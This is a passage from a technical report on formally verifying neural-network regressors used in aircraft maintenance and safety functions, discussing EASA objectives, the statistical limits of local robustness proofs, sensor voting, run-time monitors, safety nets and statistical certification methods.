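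Collins allows larger errors in fewer inputs than this study does. Its maximum of 16 inputs is close to the 17 that change when noise affects every engine quantity at one step, but the errors can reach 40 per cent instead of 5. Neither set of tests includes a sensor that reads zero throughout the window.

Pal and colleagues also examined monotonicity for the engine, but in a different sense from Collins. They fitted a straight line to the calculated RUL limits over time and took its downward slope as a guarantee that the predicted RUL decreases. However, a fitted line can slope downward even when some values rise, as with 50, 48, 49 and 46. The Collins property requires that a higher wear reading at a given moment can never lengthen the predicted life. Even a prediction that fell at every step of that engine's recorded life would not establish this.

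## What a proof contributes to robustness assurance

As Cofer explains, two kinds of evidence used to approve conventional avionics software do not work for neural networks. Developers trace each line of code to a requirement, but no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement. They also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but a few inputs can exercise a whole network without revealing unintended behaviour. In the tent network, for example, the inputs −1 and 1 put both ReLUs through both of their states. The output is 0 each time, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would miss the peak of 1 between them, whereas a sound verifier would account for it.

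A proof can therefore fill a gap in robustness assurance. However, a verifier only proves or disproves a mathematical statement about a network, while a regulator approves a system for a particular use.

### EASA's objectives and ForMuLA

In Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, objectives marked LM concern the trained model, and those marked IMP concern the inference model, which is the version that runs on the final computer.

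| Objective | What the applicant has to verify |
|---|---|
| LM-11 | The learning algorithm is stable: small changes in the training data or the random starting weights do not upset the result |
| LM-12 | The trained model is stable throughout the ODD |
| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions |
| IMP-06 | Converting and optimising the model has not damaged its properties |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | The inference model is also stable and robust |

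EASA mentions formal methods under two of these objectives. For LM-13, it calls them promising but says they currently appear "limited to local evaluations". For IMP-06, it expects that specific verification methods, such as formal methods, will be necessary. This wording is firmer, but IMP-06 concerns the model's conversion to the final computer, which the Airbus and Collins results do not address.

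LM-12 covers the whole ODD, so proofs around test points can meet only part of the objective. A proof about one finished network is of little use for LM-11, which concerns what would happen if the developer retrained the network. The developer could retrain it several times and verify each version.

ForMuLA, the joint project of EASA and Collins, linked formal methods to these objectives. EASA announced that the project would address the stability of learning algorithms (LM-11) and of trained models (LM-12). In its summary, EASA added robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. By their wording, these correspond to LM-13 and LM-10 respectively. LM-10 requires the applicant to verify the trained model against its requirements. The bearing estimator's monotonicity and "if-then" properties are such requirements.

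The ForMuLA report deliberately recommends no specific tools. Cofer says the report proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's term for a method it expects to accept for meeting an objective. His slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader" among the goals, so the company had an interest in a favourable result.

The MLEAP research project, which overlapped with ForMuLA, tested its methods on three other applications. EASA lists them as speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and visual inspection for maintenance. None of them predicts a physical quantity such as stress, so ForMuLA is the closer precedent for regressors.

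### What is in force in late 2026

None of the documents that explain how to verify a neural network for an aircraft is binding yet.

| Document | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with obligations that apply in phases |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
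| EASA's first proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA's second proposal, for individual aviation domains | Still to come |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard | Draft |

The two EASA proposals belong to rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA presents the first as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, this proposal sets general standards for AI that assists or cooperates with people, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of 10 September. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, dated the second proposal to 2026. It will incorporate the general framework into the rules for each domain.

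A stress or RUL estimator that advises a maintenance engineer would probably be "Level 1", which EASA (2026) defines as AI that supports a person's analysis or decisions. Issue 02 already covers this level. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026), which matter less for these estimators.

EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, is writing ED-324 with its American counterpart SAE International, which calls the same document ARP6983. The target date has slipped from June 2026, as stated in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The supporting information and worked use cases, which could matter most to a company with a first application, are due in June 2027.

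*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance. SAE and EUROCAE presented their draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. A shared standard would spare manufacturers from preparing two sets of evidence.

### From the proof to the claim

EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific regulators suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions and how it connects to the safety assessment. Suppose an applicant claims that one faulty load sensor will never make a stress network predict a dangerously low stress, and that a verifier has proved local stability at 1,000 test points. The claim follows only if all of these are also true:

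- The input sets contain everything the fault can do to the network's inputs.
- Every prediction within the tolerance is safe.
- The test points represent the ODD.
- The computer in service runs the function that the verifier examined.
- The verifier is right.

Engineers can test the first condition by collecting faults from service records and simulations and checking whether each one falls inside the input set, which takes only a few comparisons per fault. If 300 independent, representative faults all fall inside, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of faults fall outside it. The check cannot cover a type of fault that nobody has recorded or simulated.

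To test the tolerance, engineers can assume the worst predictions it allows and repeat the maintenance calculation. In the earlier fatigue example, stresses 5 per cent too low made the estimated life about 29 per cent too long. If the programme schedules an inspection at a third of the estimated life, the inspection then falls at 43 per cent of the true life instead of 33 per cent. That may be acceptable. If the programme replaces the part at 90 per cent of the estimated life, the replacement comes at 116 per cent of the true life, after the part may have failed. The same tolerance is therefore adequate for one maintenance policy and dangerous for another. (These are invented policies, and they leave out the network's ordinary error, which comes on top.)

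### What 1,000 proved points establish

Suppose a share p of all operating points is unstable. The chance that n independent, representative test points include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent with n = 1,000 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

Even if a verifier proves the property at all 1,000 sampled points, up to 0.3 per cent of operating points could still be unstable, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of points sampled.

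Points in flight data are rarely independent. If the 1,000 points come from 50 flights and points from the same flight behave alike, the effective sample size is closer to 50, and the limit rises to about 6 per cent.

Retraining can also undermine the calculation. EASA suggests adding counterexamples to the training data but warns that reworking a model after testing may invalidate the test data. If the counterexamples came from around the test points, the new network has in effect trained on those points. A perfect score on them would no longer support the 0.3 per cent figure, and the developer would need new test points.

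Critical aircraft functions have to meet much smaller numbers. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give the limit for a function such as flight control as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. It is tempting to conclude that the proofs fall short by a factor of three million, but one figure is a share of operating points and the other is a rate over time. A rough conversion needs several more numbers:

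dangerous predictions per hour ≈ λ · p · v · w.

Here λ is the number of relevant disturbances per hour, v is the chance that a disturbance at an unstable point actually breaks the tolerance, and w is the chance that nothing else catches the bad prediction. (The formula treats these as independent.)

If p = 0.003, v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a sensor fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours leads to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous predictions per hour, which is below the limit. Noise that disturbs a prediction every second leads to about 0.01 per hour, or one every four days of operation. A verifier supplies evidence only about p, so the other numbers have to come from sensor reliability data and the design of the surrounding system.

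Reducing p itself to 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion proved points. At the speed of the faster Airbus run, the computation would take about 19 months, which is conceivable, but collecting the data would be unrealistic. At one independent point per flight, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft making five flights a day would need more than 1,600 years to supply them.

### The code that actually runs

Engineers usually change a network between training and service. They freeze the weights, convert the file to another format, perhaps switch to arithmetic that needs less computation, and compile the result. EASA accepts such optimisations at this stage only if they don't change the model's behaviour or performance, within stated tolerances.

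Suppose the deployed network f̂ differs from the verified network f by at most η throughout the input set. Then

|f̂(x′) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + 2η.

If the tolerance is 1 and η is 0.02, the verifier has to prove a limit of 0.96 on the original network. Finding η is the hard part. One of EASA's suggestions is to compare the outputs of both versions on the same test data, but this measures the difference only at the tested points.

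Comparing a network's outputs before and after its weights are rounded could easily miss the worst case if the comparison uses only ordinary data. If a neuron has 216 inputs between −1 and 1, and each weight is rounded to the nearest 1/256, each rounding error is at most 1/512. The neuron's weighted sum can therefore change by up to 216/512, or about 0.42. When the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is below 0.02.

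Verifying the deployed network itself avoids the need for η, provided the verifier models the same arithmetic. EASA waives its comparison of the training and target platforms if the applicant verifies all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. For the hardware, EASA expects existing guidance to cover conventional processors and several kinds of custom chip, but says graphics processors will need new guidance.

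### Trusting the verifier

A proof, unlike a counterexample, is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. The soundness bug that Troxell and colleagues found shows that a tool can report a property as proved when it is false.

EASA's 2026 paper discusses a similar problem for AI-based tools. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output, but an organisation that relies on unverified output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Formal verification tools are not AI-based tools in this sense, but the same reasoning fits them well.

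Running a second verifier, as suggested for the bearing benchmark, helps less if both tools use the same library to compute linear bounds, because they would share its bugs. A verifier could also record every split and bound in its proof so that a much smaller program could recheck them in exact arithmetic. Engineers would then have to trust only the small program and the translation of the requirement into the verifier's format, where a sign error would go undetected no matter how many verifiers they ran.

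### How a proved bound becomes a sensor requirement

If a verifier proves that a network tolerates an error of up to B on each input, B can serve as the interface that Cheng and colleagues proposed between sensors and network. The number of sensors then determines how accurate each one must be.

Suppose two sensors measure the same load, and a healthy sensor is always within e of the true value. The system uses the first reading unless the two differ by more than a threshold t. Two healthy sensors can differ by up to 2e, so t must be at least 2e to avoid false alarms. If the first sensor fails, its error can reach t + e without an alarm, because the healthy sensor may be off by e. With t at its minimum of 2e, the undetected error can reach 3e.

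| Arrangement | Largest error that can reach the network | If e = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no check | Anything in the signal range | Anything in the signal range |
| Two sensors with a comparison | 3e | 15 |
| Median of three, one failed | e | 5 |
| Median of three, two failed in the same way | Anything in the signal range | Anything in the signal range |

If the proof holds for B = 12, two sensors with e = 5 are not good enough. The designers can add a third sensor or improve the two they have until e is at most 4. With e = 4, they might allow 1 for noise and 1.5 for calibration, which leaves 1.5 for drift. If the sensors drift by 0.1 a month, maintenance staff have to recalibrate them every 15 months.

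Voting therefore reduces one arbitrary sensor failure to a small perturbation. A proof that covers healthy sensor error also covers a sensor that reads zero, as long as two others outvote it, so small-perturbation proofs are more useful than they seem. They don't cover failures with a common cause, which still need the wide input sets described earlier.

The sensor accuracy requirement must be based on the smallest proven B. If the verifier proves B = 12 at most test points but only B = 6 at others, the two sensors need an accuracy of 2, unless they are more accurate under the conditions where B = 6. The bounds for different channels must also come from a single proof in which all the channels vary at the same time.

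### Range checks, monitors and fallbacks

A range check rejects readings outside a channel's normal limits. If a dead sensor reads zero, the check catches it only when zero is outside those limits. Loads that change sign during a flight routinely pass through zero, so the check would accept the dead sensor's reading. When the check rejects a reading, the software has to withhold the prediction or replace the reading with another value. Engineers also need to verify the network with that replacement value.

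Run-time monitors check all the inputs together. Cofer's list of tools includes a detector for inputs unlike the training data. A simpler monitor could accept an input only if it lies inside a set that the verifier has examined. With 1,000 boxes and 216 inputs, this needs at most 216,000 pairs of comparisons, which a computer makes almost instantly. The network would then never give a prediction outside the proved sets, but it might hardly ever give one, because a new flight will seldom fall within 5 per cent of a recorded one on all 216 loads.

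A monitor of this kind cannot detect sensor readings that are wrong but plausible. If a frozen sensor makes the readings resemble an earlier flight, they may fall inside a proved box, and the prediction will be correct only for the earlier flight.

A fallback takes over when a check fails. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route, and separate software predicts where both aircraft will go and selects a plan. The trials included a deliberately defective network. Verification can show where a fallback matters. Collins used a verifier to examine a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that the aircraft did not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance.

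This arrangement works because checking a route is much easier than planning one. A stress prediction is harder to check, since a quick and accurate way to calculate the stress would make the network unnecessary. But when a monitor flags a stress prediction on the ground, engineers have time to run the slow simulation or return the aircraft to the standard inspection schedule. A braking-distance warning doesn't allow that time, because it has to arrive before the aircraft reaches the end of the runway.

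### Safety nets

A safety net stores the correct answers for cases where a network is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), studies the idea using simplified versions of ACAS X, a future collision-avoidance system. ACAS X chooses its advice from tables too large for current avionics. Even a horizontal table reduced by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

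The DLR team trained networks to reproduce the tables and then compared every entry. The best designs, with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons, were right for at least 97 per cent of the entries. A lookup table holds the entries the network gets wrong, and the system consults it before the network. Together, the network and lookup table took up almost a thousand times less space than the original horizontal table and more than ten times less than the vertical one. They match the original at every entry regardless of the network's accuracy, because a less accurate network only needs a larger lookup table.

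The guarantee applies to the grid points in the original tables. An earlier version of the method divided a reduced horizontal problem into 304,000 boxes and formally verified the network over each one, so the check also covered the space between grid points. Boxes that the verifier could not decide went into the lookup table. This is a good use of "unknown" results, which would otherwise not help an applicant. A system that checks only grid points could round each input to the nearest grid point at run time, which would introduce an error of up to half a grid step.

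The method would also suit some regressors with few inputs. For a braking-distance network with six inputs, dividing each input's range into 20 steps gives 64 million cells. If the network might underestimate the distance in 3 per cent of them, the system stores a safe distance for about 1.9 million cells, which takes about 15 megabytes at eight bytes each. The same division for a stress network with 216 loads as inputs would give too many cells for any computer to store or even go through one by one.

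### The case for approving small models first

One of two starting points Cofer proposes is functions whose failure has only minor consequences. For these, developers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements, with some additional documentation of the data, the ODD and the architecture.

The other is small models with a "simple" ODD of a few scalar inputs. Cofer would allow these even at level A, aviation's most demanding development assurance level, if the applicant completes the full learning-assurance process and justifies the absence of unintended behaviour. Formal methods are one way to justify that absence, as are conventional mathematics and extremely dense test data. He thinks complex networks, such as those for vision, cannot yet meet these objectives.

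According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers have shown that some machine-learning systems, including one that recognises runway signs, are compatible with conventional development processes up to level C.

The two main industrial cases fit Cofer's second category only partly. Their networks are small but take many inputs, with 216 loads in one case and at least 400 condition-indicator readings in the other. A braking-distance surrogate fits much better.

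The number of inputs determines whether local proofs can together cover the whole input domain. In the earlier three-input example, 1,000 cells cover the entire domain, but 1,000 queries around test points of a 216-input network leave almost all of its domain unexamined. This gap in coverage is the main objection to relying on local proofs, and Cofer's proposal avoids it only by excluding larger models.

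### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl would replace proofs with statistics for larger networks. In their scheme, an authority fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. A method called RoMA then samples random disturbances around an input and records the network's highest score for a wrong class. If these scores follow a bell curve, or a standard transformation makes them do so, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error. For a regressor, RoMA could instead record how far a prediction exceeds its limits.

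On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Estimates this accurate are useful for comparing networks, but if the 1 per cent means one percentage point, it is ten million times the limit of 10⁻⁹.

Estimates of very small probabilities assume that the bell curve holds far beyond any sampled value. In the earlier model, which adds up 216 inputs between −1 and 1, the output exceeds 100 with a probability below 10⁻³⁰ if the inputs vary randomly and independently. A statistical method would therefore classify this as negligible, while a verifier would report that the output can exceed 100. Both results are correct, but the verifier's is the relevant one if a single fault pushes many inputs in the same direction.

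A companion method, gRoMA, averages the results over randomly chosen inputs and uses a standard inequality to bound the error of the average. With 1,000 inputs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A margin of one in a billion at the same confidence would require nearly 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs.

The Airbus stress network has 330 hidden neurons, and manufacturers have access to the weights of their own models. Levy and Perl's objections to formal verification, that it is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons and requires access to the weights, therefore matter little for these regressors.

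Statistics can also support a whole chain of models. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* describes one from the Technical University of Madrid and Airbus Defence and Space that covers 38 places on the wing of a tactical aircraft. The chain first predicts stresses from flight parameters, then fatigue damage from average stresses, and finally the number of flights until a detectable crack appears. The argument for certification relies on statistical validation and uncertainty estimates.

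The pipeline treats flights as independent and assumes that variations between them average out over 800 to 13,000 flights. This is reasonable for gusts, since a random error of 5 per cent per flight shrinks to less than 0.2 per cent when averaged over 800 flights. But if a sensor always reads 5 per cent low, averaging does not reduce the error. Statistical validation on data from healthy sensors would not reveal this problem, whereas a verifier could treat the bias as one unknown and bound its effect on the stresses.

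### Global verification

A proof over the entire ODD would directly answer the objection about gaps. The global methods described earlier compare two copies of a network over a wide domain, but they can run out of time or memory even on modestly sized classifiers. Dividing the domain into cells is more promising when there are few inputs.

The fatigue pipeline's stress network is a good candidate for formal verification because, in flight, it uses only six flight parameters and a code for the location on the wing. Dividing each parameter's range into five steps gives 15,625 cells per location, or about 594,000 across all locations. If a verifier took a tenth of a second per cell, it would check them all in less than 17 hours and could then split any cells left undecided. The ground model is simpler because it predicts one stress from fuel weight with a quadratic formula, whose extremes an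 engineer can calculate by hand.

The later stages need different tolerances. The damage networks were trained on logarithms, so a fixed tolerance on their output is a relative tolerance on the damage. With base-10 logarithms, an increase of 0.1 in the output raises the damage by about 26 per cent. A verifier could pass the proved range of stresses to the damage networks, and then the resulting range of damage to the model that predicts life. Each step would overestimate the range somewhat, because the ranges ignore how the stresses vary together. The final range could therefore be too wide to be useful even if all three stages are stable.
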